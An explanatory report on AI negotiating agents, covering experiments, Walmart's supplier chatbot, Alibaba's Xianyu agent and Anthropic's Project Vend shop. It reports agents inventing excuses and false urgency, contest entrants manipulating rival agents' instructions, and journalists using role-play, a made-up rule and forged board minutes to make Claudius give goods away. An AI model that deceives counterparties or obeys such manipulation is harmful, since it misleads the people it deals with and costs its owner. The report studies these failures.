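Some volunteers wanted a friendly agent, including one who wanted to "be thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the buyers would be his coworkers. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and picked out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic then compared their results with everyone else's.

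Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and after adjusting for asking price the difference shrank to about $1 (p = 0.28). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.78). The agents could follow instructions about style. Rowan's agent, for example, played a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout the bike sale, as Rowan had asked.

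Anthropic's numbers are not enough to support its inference that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. The confidence interval for aggressive buyers runs from paying about $3 less per item to paying about $4 more, so an instruction to lowball could have been worth as much as having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which how people prompted their agents affected the results. Telling agents to bargain more aggressively also raised their win rate in the game based on Risk.

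### Weighing one office's market

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the model, and they traded with colleagues using money the company gave them. Many wanted to get rid of things they no longer used, and few would have bargained hard over a dollar. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Stakes this low could make the difference between models harder to see, because an agent told to be nice to coworkers has less reason to use an advantage.

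Anthropic published the study and sells both models, so it benefits commercially from a finding that people do better with the more expensive one. However, it released its estimates and methods in an appendix, and described the hidden disadvantage of Haiku users as uncomfortable.

The size of the gap between the models matters more for a private AI negotiator. Haiku was Anthropic's smallest model and Opus its largest. A company that kept a new model to itself would usually face people who could use the best public one, which would normally be a closer match to its own. The study did not test that smaller gap, or an AI agent bargaining with a person.

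Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. This is much lower than the 12% in the office market, and the type of goods may explain the difference. A new phone has a known retail price and leaves little room to bargain, while some goods in the office market, such as 19 ping-pong balls, had no known going rate.

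The same article describes a more expensive failure, in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000 and the agent agreed to $900.

Agents in the office market also made things up. While two of them arranged a day out with an employee's dog, one said it had replied late because it was busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person on the internet. The false excuse was harmless here, but in a contract negotiation a false statement by an agent could expose its owner to a legal claim.

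### Enlarging the surplus or taking more of it

A better model could improve its owner's terms by creating value or by claiming more of it. Project Deal's results can't separate these two explanations well, because Anthropic knew the sellers' limits but did not measure the full surplus. Liang and Xu could measure it in their supply negotiations, where only the buyer knew the level of demand. They discuss Project Deal and argue that more capable agents reliably create value but do not reliably capture it.

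Each unit in their game costs the seller $30 to make and resells for $60. A buyer who expects low demand will sell about 40 units on average. If that buyer orders 50, it can expect to sell about 39 of them and take in about $2,350. The 50 units cost the seller $1,500 to make, so any payment between $1,500 and $2,350 leaves both sides better off. A buyer who agrees to pay $2,500 can expect to lose money.

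Liang and Xu sorted their nine models into three tiers and first had each model bargain with itself.

| Tier | Share of the possible surplus | Deals in which one side lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The losing deals in the last column are the clearest danger of a weak agent, since every agent had instructions to reject them. Two of the three baseline models caused nearly all of these deals. GPT-4o mini was involved in a losing deal 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20.0% of the time. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. The third baseline model is a reasoning model, and its rate was 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Simple software can check for this before anyone signs, so a party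 with a weak model can protect itself from the worst deals without a better negotiator.

The top models' lead in creating value also depends on whether delay is penalized. They took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, against 2.75 for the baseline models. After Liang and Xu deducted the delay penalty they had set for each side, the three tiers were nearly level, at 65% to 68% of the possible surplus. But rounds between AI agents take seconds, so the penalty would often be small in practice.

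### Who takes the larger share

Liang and Xu report that their design explains only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share of the surplus. Of that 15%, the patience of the two sides accounts for 90% and the tier of the model for 8%. These figures are weak evidence about the effects of unequal access, because they come from negotiations in which each model faced itself, so neither side had an advantage in ability.

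A better test comes from negotiations between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, a pairing much like Opus and Haiku. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus as a seller and 52.3% as a buyer, an average of 58.6%. That is close to the 60.3% that GPT-5 took from the business students on price. In the house sale, a 58.6% share would raise the seller's price from $450,000, an even split, to about $458,600, a much smaller gain than the rival bid added. Part of GPT-5.2's gain as a seller came from holding out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did in the same position.

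The table also shows that a seller using GPT-5-mini against a buyer using GPT-5.2 would gain 14 points of the surplus by switching to GPT-5.2, while a buyer in the same position would gain less than three. OpenAI's models tended to favour the seller whichever model was buying, so a better buying agent could gain less.

Liang and Xu then paired the best models from three companies. Each row averages a model's results against the other two.

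| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | about 60% | 27.3% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max created as much value as GPT-5.2 when each negotiated against itself, but it gave up nearly three quarters of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max tended to counter with its cost plus a margin. This difference in style is as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker can matter more than its capability in determining which side gets the larger share.

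Their data support the narrower conclusion that equally advanced models can bargain very differently, since all three models were their makers' best. The pairings don't show a weak model from one company beating a strong one from another, which would be a real challenge to Project Deal. Gemini 3 Pro also took a larger share than GPT-5.2 in the *PieArena* tournament, which offers some support for a lasting difference between makers' models.

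Leverage still affected the split more than the model's tier or maker did. When OpenAI's models negotiated with each other, buyers took about 67% of the surplus if each round of delay cost them 10% and the seller 60%. They took about 26% when those costs were reversed. This gap of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini as buyers.

Bargaining theory predicts an even wider gap between patient and impatient buyers. When each model played itself, a very impatient buyer got 40% of the surplus, against a predicted 13%, and a very patient one got 71%, against a predicted 91%. All nine models settled closer to an even split than the theory predicts. Like the small models in the house sale that ignored their other options, these agents did not make full use of a strong position, so a model that did could gain more than a more persuasive one.

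Liang and Xu suggest that owners could gain by telling an agent to act as if they were more or less patient than they are. When sellers lost 30% of the value each round, seven of the nine models earned the most if their instructions stated a loss of only 10%. But the experiment gave both agents the patience figures as facts, so the buyer never doubted them. In a real negotiation, a seller who pretends to be in no hurry has to convince the other side. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they have not tested negotiations in which one side's patience is hidden.

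### Ruthless agents and lost deals

If a stronger model wins by pushing harder, it may lose deals that a gentler one would close. The largest set of evidence on this comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. Every agent was GPT-4o mini, and the 278 entrants competed by writing its instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another, in both roles, over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

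Agents closed 68% of the chair negotiations on average, with individual agents ranging from 40% to 86%. If a deal was possible every time, an agent that closed 86% and took half the surplus in each deal would average 43% of the surplus across all its negotiations. An agent that closed 40% would average only 40% even if it took the whole surplus in every deal.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each entrant's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Its scores agreed well with one researcher's. Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points in the rental and job exercises. In the deals they closed, however, they took less than cold agents, while dominant agents took more.

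An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to put rapport first, but also to use whatever it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it. The school's announcement says that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones, but this leaves out the disadvantage of warmth in the deals that do close.

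Warmth was correlated with success but may not have caused it, because entrants wrote the instructions themselves, and those who thought of making their agents friendly may have written better instructions in other ways. The winner, "NegoMate", told the model to prepare for each negotiation by analysing its role, ranking the issues and setting a walk-away point, which resembles the planning steps in the *PieArena* harness. Some entrants also did well by having their agents manipulate the other agent's instructions, exploiting a weakness that human negotiators don't share.

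Instructions therefore mattered far more here than in Project Deal. In the rental exercise, the average score per negotiation ranged from 1,378 points for the weakest agent to 2,460 for the strongest, though all of them ran on the same model. Much of the contrast between the two studies probably comes from their design. Vaccaro and colleagues began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. Their entrants also had days to test and revise what they wrote. In Project Deal, the office volunteers made a request or two in a short interview, and Opus and Haiku kept whatever bargaining habits they had.

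Like the *PieArena* harness, this suggests that a party with a public model could use better instructions to partly offset a private model's advantage. The size of this effect is unknown, because the competition used one small model from 2024, and a stronger model might gain as much from the same instructions.

Entrants mostly learned the wrong lesson from the first round, in which agents haggled over a used table. After seeing how their agents performed, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their instructions less warm and more dominant on average. Agents closed 75% of the table negotiations but 68% of those over a chair in the final. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the final's lower rates to more complicated exercises, but the chair negotiation, like the table one, was only about price. The tougher instructions may partly explain the drop.

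Each pair of agents negotiated an exercise only once in given roles, with no earlier deals to remember, so the competition can't show whether a reputation for ruthlessness would hurt an agent more over time. Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The agents in the chair exercise had a better alternative, since each could buy or sell the same chair at a used-furniture shop, and about a third of the negotiations ended without a deal.

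## AI bargaining in real trade: suppliers, shoppers and an office shop

The agents in MIT's competition bargained over imaginary chairs, and those in Project Deal traded for one week among colleagues. By then, companies were already using AI agents in ordinary trade, starting with deals that people had considered too small to negotiate.

### Walmart's neglected contracts

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it saved. A 3% saving on a $50,000 contract is $1,500, which a few days of a buyer's time would use up. Walmart licensed a negotiating chatbot from the company Pactum in 2019 and began a three-month pilot in Canada in January 2021.

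The pilot covered things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart's buyers picked suppliers that did enough business with the company to justify a negotiation and would probably welcome one. They decided in advance what Walmart would concede and what it wanted in return. Walmart's lawyers checked the script and the resulting contract.

The chatbot exchanged typed messages with a person at the supplier, who could take as long as they liked to reply. Walmart wanted either more time to pay its bills or a discount for paying early. In return, it could give up its right to end the contract immediately without a reason and promise 30, 60 or 90 days' notice instead. It also offered some suppliers the chance to sell it more in exchange for lower prices. For example, if Walmart pays a truck repair firm 10 days after receiving a bill, the chatbot might ask for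 45 days to pay and offer 60 days' notice, and the firm might counter with 30 days to pay.

Some of these trades create value. A notice period matters little to Walmart if it rarely drops a supplier overnight, but it could matter a lot to a small firm with staff to pay. Changing the payment date can either create value or destroy it. If the repair firm borrows at 10% a year, waiting another 30 days for $100,000 costs it about $820. If Walmart borrows at 5%, the delay saves it only about $410. Later payment therefore shrinks the surplus unless the notice period makes up for it. Paying 30 days earlier in return for a $600 discount would leave both sides better off.

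Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 57 of them (64%) in an average of 11 days. Walmart had needed a 20% agreement rate to cover its costs. It saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart revised the scripts and took the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, and the average saving rose to 3%.

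In interviews after the pilot, 83% of suppliers called the system easy to use and liked being able to make counteroffers in their own time. The president of a bakery-equipment maker said that in face-to-face talks he often had to respond to questions he hadn't seen in advance. Several suppliers would have preferred to meet a person, and others disliked the wordy script, which did not let them return to an earlier step. But the interviews covered only suppliers that had reached a deal, leaving out the third that had not, the group most likely to complain.

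MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives different figures for the same kind of survey, with 67% of respondents finding the system easy to use and 83% liking the counteroffers. It also puts Walmart's average savings at 7% to 10%, but doesn't explain the rise from 3%. Walmart had by then extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers, where there may have been more room for savings.

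None of this is independent evidence. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article, ran the project at Walmart. The 68% and 3% figures also appear in a company release quoted in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, so their repetition in the press doesn't make them more reliable.

The savings are also weak evidence of the chatbot's skill. Walmart compared the new terms with ones that nobody had negotiated, and it never tested the chatbot against a human buyer with the same suppliers. It is also one of the largest customers a small firm could have, so it had a lot of leverage in each session. The pilot does support the claim that a cheap negotiation can be better than none.

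### Where the procurement agents stand in 2026

Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the phone company Vodafone now use AI negotiators on a large scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). They differ in how much they let the software decide.

Walmart gives AI more autonomy in supplier negotiations than Maersk or Vodafone does. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without a person's approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone uses AI to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts, but people still make the critical decisions.

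Recent figures on results are scarce, and most come from the companies selling the software. Pactum claims on its website that Walmart has used its agents to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum's case study *A top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates* claims a 96% success rate for an unnamed customer. Trucking rates rise and fall with the market, so part of that 29% may not come from bargaining. Maersk also has an interest in Pactum's success, since it backed the company's $20 million funding round in 2024, according to the business school IMD.

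The larger figures for Maersk and Walmart also need careful reading. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that automated negotiation saved Maersk 7% to 8% on $1 billion of annual spending, but that figure covers several methods, and Maersk had run more than 10,000 online auctions by June 2023. An auction lowers prices because rival suppliers bid against one another, so its savings come from the buyer's outside options. Maersk mainly uses the chatbot for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify a full auction.

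The Maersk chatbot may still create value by bargaining earlier than people would have time to. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Pactum's chief executive says the chatbot contacts local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port. Truckers get guaranteed work, and Maersk doesn't have to rush to find trucks when the ship arrives.

Newer companies sell similar agents to retailers. Duvo.ai's software uses the prices of materials, labour and transport to estimate what a product should cost. It then works out a range that the retailer would pay and accepts or rejects the supplier's proposals. If a supplier gets angry or keeps refusing, the software hands the conversation to a person. Duvo.ai's chief executive told Modern Retail that nobody should expect it to be fully autonomous.

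### Haggling for second-hand sellers

Like Walmart's buyers, sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace, have too little time to negotiate over small sums. A buyer asks for a discount while the seller is at work, gets no reply and goes elsewhere. In *FishBargain* (2025), Kong, Han and colleagues at Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, describe an agent that replies and haggles for the seller.

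The agent splits the job into three parts. The first extracts the buyer's offer from the conversation, including indirect offers. If a bicycle is listed at 500 yuan and the buyer asks for 20% off, it works out step by step that the offer is 400 yuan. The second part considers what the buyer might do next, then chooses an action, such as countering, refusing or closing the deal. It also picks a style of argument at random from a list that includes praising the product, comparing it with others and creating urgency. In the third part, the language model writes the message, but a separate formula sets any price in it by drawing a number at random between a lower and an upper bound, based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price.

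Choosing the argument at random is risky. To create urgency, the agent may tell a buyer that the item could sell out or soon rise in price, and Kong and colleagues describe no check on whether this is true.

They collected 11,130 real haggling conversations from Xianyu, covering 1,492 product categories, and compared versions of the agent. GPT-4o judged whether each conversation led to a deal and at what price. The last column shows how far the final price was above the seller's minimum, as a share of the gap between that minimum and the asking price.

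| Version | Deals reached | Average turns | Share of the gap kept by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3% | 5.20 | 4.8% |
| With price extraction only | 68.2% | 4.80 | 14.9% |
| With chosen actions only | 56.1% | 5.36 | 11.3% |
| With styles of argument only | 59.6% | 5.15 | 9.6% |
| With anticipation of the buyer only | 60.8% | 5.15 | 11.7% |
| Full agent | 69.3% | 4.78 | 15.4% |

Reading the buyer's price correctly produced almost all of the improvement. Once the agent could do that, the more elaborate parts, which were meant to provide bargaining skill, added about one percentage point to the deal rate.

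Even the full agent gave up most of the difference between the asking price and the lowest price the seller would accept. If the bicycle's seller would take 400 yuan, the baseline would sell it for about 405 and the full agent for about 415. Kong and colleagues say a higher figure in the last column benefits the buyer, but their formula gives its highest value when the buyer pays the full asking price, so a higher figure must favour the seller.

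Thousands of sellers have tried the agent. But Kong and colleagues don't compare their sales or prices with those of sellers who haggled for themselves, so its effect on real trade is unknown. Much of any benefit might come from prompt replies rather than skilled bargaining.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave an agent far more freedom, putting Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes instructions to "generate profits" and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The quoted passage includes no minimum price or margin.

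In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when "99% of your customers" were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A 25% discount loses money on any item marked up by less than a third, so an item that cost $10 and normally sells for $13 would bring in $9.75.

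Claudius made its largest losses with little persuasion from customers. After staff began asking for metal cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for about $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, but poor records and a lack of research did at least as much damage.

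### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It added a record of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, it had to research both. The quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic.

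Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so other concessions replaced some of the discounts and free items. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, which shared Claudius's blind spots because it ran on the same model. A company that uses a second copy of its negotiator to check the first would have the same problem.

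The shop largely stopped having weeks that lost money, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic says the compulsory research was one of the most useful changes. But it made the changes together, and it acknowledges that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a better model.

People still exploited the shop in ways that had little to do with haggling. One employee proposed fixing a price for January onions in advance and settling the difference later. Seymour supported the idea until another employee pointed out that the US had banned onion futures in 1958. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Claudius also accepted one employee's claim, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent, and ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the actual CEO.

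### The newsroom test

In late 2025 Anthropic installed a Claudius shop at the Wall Street Journal, where Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, describes what nearly 70 journalists did to it. The first version used Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase. According to her article, which To Vima also published, one reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all. Another accused it of breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. By then it had also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which it gave away, and was more than $1,000 in debt. (The newspaper returned the PlayStation.)

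The second version had Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, and for a while it refused price cuts and odd requests. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story forged a company document and the minutes of an imaginary board meeting, which suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Seymour, which eventually accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations had filled Claude's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, so it lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one it sells. Neither point explains why much the same setup made money in Anthropic's own offices. The more likely reason for the difference is that the journalists were trying to break the system, and had practised by the second version.

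### Limits that a counterparty can't argue away

The journalists emptied the shop by convincing Claudius that its owner wanted it to give everything away, not by beating it at haggling. In the house sale, this would be like a buyer persuading the seller's agent that the seller had decided to donate the house.

Suppliers had no such opening with Walmart's chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review describes its outcomes as deterministic, meaning that it can only produce results Walmart has approved in advance. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises the same approach, in which limits are fixed before launch and anything outside them goes to a person. The Xianyu agent's price formula gives sellers some of this protection, because a buyer's sob story can change the wording of a counteroffer but not the bounds on its price.

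Shoppers' agents are getting similar limits. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported that Walmart would let customers approve each purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50 or $200. A cap enforced at the checkout would have stopped the agent in Stanford HAI's example from paying $900 on a $500 budget. But a cap doesn't help an agent get a good price, since an agent with a $200 cap can still pay $200 for headphones worth $120.

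Claudius had no fixed limits of this kind, and it controlled prices, discounts and purchasing requests, which gave customers more things to ask for. Customers could also try as often as they liked because a failed trick had no consequences for them, whereas Walmart's suppliers risked losing a customer. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working and 70 people made five independent attempts each, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. A single success could set every price to zero for everyone.

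*a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 from October 2026, quotes Vladimir Keil, who runs a procurement start-up called Lio, as saying that companies ignored purchases under $50,000 before AI agents, so there is almost no risk in having a mediocre agent negotiate them. His argument holds for Walmart's pilot, where the approved terms kept the chatbot from making a ruinous deal. It fails when an agent can agree to terms worse than the ones already in place, as with Claudius, which would have lost less money by selling nothing.

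Better instructions can close part of this gap. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market run by AI agents, tells each agent "You are not a courtesy chatbot", warns it against revealing its highest price or its urgency, and tells buyers to leave bad deals. These instructions are sensible, and the one about the highest price could have helped Rowan's agent in Project Deal. But a persuasive customer can still try to talk an agent out of its instructions, as customers did with Claudius, which had been told to make a profit.

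Limiting a chatbot to approved trades also prevents it from finding ones that nobody thought of beforehand, such as a supplier charging less for larger orders in winter. Finding such trades is one of the main things a skilled negotiator does, and the most valuable deals usually have the most terms to settle. A company can set a lowest acceptable price for a sale of shares, but it can't list in advance every combination of voting rights, board seats and payment dates that an investor might propose.

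Lio's agents start with purchases of $10,000 or $20,000, and a person approves every message before it goes out. Customers give the agents more authority as they come to trust them, in some cases over purchases worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, specialist engineers stay involved and the software acts as an adviser during the talks. In Keil's example, a supplier says that oil has gone up 10% and asks for 10% more. The software shows that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part and puts a fair increase at about 4%. But 30% of 10% is 3%, so the negotiator should still check the software's arithmetic.

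## How people bargain when they know the other side is an AI

Customers of Anthropic's office shop knew they were dealing with an AI, and many tried to outwit it. People might do the same to a company's private AI negotiator if they knew or suspected it was an AI. Economists and psychologists have tested how knowing the other side is an AI changes the way people bargain, mostly with small sums and simple rules. People who know could adjust to the AI's skill or just become less generous.

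### An experiment in Osaka

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues had 78 students at the University of Osaka divide 100 points with an opponent, using rules from a 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth. The first player offers the second some of the points. The second player can accept or make a counteroffer, and the first can then accept that or make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

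Delay reduces what the points are worth. At the second stage, each point is worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second. At the third, it is worth 0.36 and 0.16. The first player has leverage because she loses less by waiting and makes the final offer.

Fu and colleagues split the students into three groups of 26. The first group bargained with one another. The second bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the instructions named the model. The third also faced GPT-5.4, but each student had a 50% chance of being paid for the points that an AI agent had earned against somebody else. A student who was generous to the agent might therefore be helping another student. Everyone played ten rounds in randomly chosen roles and could exchange only numbers. One randomly chosen round set their pay, at 40 yen a point.

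### What purely selfish players would do

If both players care only about their own points, and each knows this about the other, the game can be solved by reasoning backwards from the last stage.

- **Third stage:** The second player gets nothing if he refuses, so the first player can offer him nothing and keep all 100 points. After the delay they are worth 100 × 0.36 = 36 to her.
- **Second stage:** The second player has to offer her something worth 36. Her points now count for 0.6 each, so he must offer 60. He keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to him.
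- **First stage:** He will accept anything worth at least 16, so she offers 16 and keeps 84.

The 84 points come entirely from leverage. If delay reduced the second player's payoff no more than it reduces the first's, his 40 points at the second stage would be worth 24 at the start, and she would have to offer him that much. Neither player has private information, so a better negotiator could gain little except by calculating more accurately or predicting when the other side will depart from pure self-interest.

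### What people did

The students were far from selfish in this sense, as only two of their 390 first offers were for 16 points or less. In the table, an unfair offer gives the second player less than 50 points, and the earnings are the students' only.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, with a person who could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by a student | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
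| Equal splits among 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair first offers that students accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average earnings as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average earnings as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

After adjusting for the round and for personal characteristics, students offered a person 3.8 points more than they offered the AI. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 6.6 points. First offers also fell by roughly a point per round against both opponents, so ten rounds of practice changed them more than the opponent's identity did.

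Players receiving offers were no more likely to refuse an unfair one from GPT-5.4 than from a person, and in the last five rounds they were significantly less likely to. Fu and colleagues suggest that as players gained experience, they increasingly saw a low offer from a person as deliberate. Students who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced a person, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. Similarly, in the four experiments of *AI-induced indifference*, with 2,425 participants, people blamed an AI less than a person for dividing money unfairly.

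GPT-5.4 offered the second player 40 points in 253 of its 260 first offers. Refusing 40 can't earn the second player more, since even winning all 100 points at the next stage would leave them with only 40. Some students refused anyway. The acceptance rates therefore measure how people respond to a mildly unequal offer from a machine, and can't show how they would treat an AI that demanded 80 or 90 points for itself.

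When someone else could benefit from the AI's earnings, students refused only three of its 126 unfair offers. They lost nothing by accepting, because accepting 40 was already their best move. When they played first, being kinder would have lost them points, and the prospect of helping another student made almost no difference to their average offer. In a survey afterwards, 24 of the 26 students said they had known that the agent's earnings could affect someone else's pay, but 15 said the rule had not influenced them much.

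### An AI label on a human player

In Osaka, the AI group's opponent, GPT-5.4, differed from a student in both its label and its behaviour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested the effect of the label alone by using only human players. They put 2,234 people into groups of three and labelled some of them as AI on the other players' screens. Nobody could see their own label.

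Each group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value steadily over two minutes, so everyone gained by settling quickly. Players could communicate only by moving around a grid of possible divisions. Each group stayed together for ten rounds.

Players labelled as human who faced one opponent with each label offered the one labelled human 3.33 points on average and the one labelled AI 2.39. In groups with both labels, people labelled as AI earned £0.73 a round and those labelled as human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. People labelled as AI also joined fewer agreements (83.5% against 88.2%), but about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined.

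The people labeled as AI were as skilled on average as everyone else, because Godazgar and colleagues assigned the labels by position and the positions at random. The lower offers were therefore not a response to any real difference in skill. They might have been reasonable at first, if players expected an AI to settle for less. But the gap in points did not shrink significantly, even though players watched these opponents bargain for ten rounds.

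People gained little from making the lower offers. In agreements between two players, those with an AI-labelled partner kept 5.37 of the 12 points and those with a human-labelled partner kept 5.26, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.089). Players with a human label benefited more clearly, earning £0.88 a round in the mixed groups compared with £0.81 in groups where everyone had a human label.

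This is better evidence on the effect of the label than the Osaka experiment, because its sample is much larger and its design holds behaviour constant. But it depends on players believing the labels, and 9% said afterwards that they had doubted them. Godazgar and colleagues also had to drop many people who left early or could not recall their opponents' labels, and they don't report whether dropouts differed by label.

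### Where the results conflict

Most other studies of this kind use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The last stage of the Osaka game is an ultimatum game.

The studies disagree about whether people are harder on an unfair AI than on an unfair person. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found that, over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game, people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a person. According to Fu and colleagues, the same people were less likely to reject an offer that favoured them if it came from an AI. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised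 its own gains or came with no explanation.

The size of the offers may explain part of this. Borthakur and colleagues gave people fair, disadvantageous and advantageous offers, while the Osaka students were offered 40 points almost every time. People may let a machine take 60% but refuse to let it take 80%. If so, a private AI negotiator that pressed for a much larger share of the surplus would meet more resistance than GPT-5.4 did. Neither experiment tested this directly, and a moderate difference in refusals could easily go undetected in samples of 26 people.

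Studies also disagree on whether it matters that a person benefits from the AI's earnings. In the Osaka experiment, people were more willing to accept offers when a person benefited, and Ozkes and colleagues found people more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. But when Godazgar and colleagues told half of their groups that an AI player was acting for a person, the gap in earnings hardly changed, at £0.15 a round against £0.16 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), in *For What It's Worth*, found strong resistance to an AI that bargained for a human who took no part in the talks.

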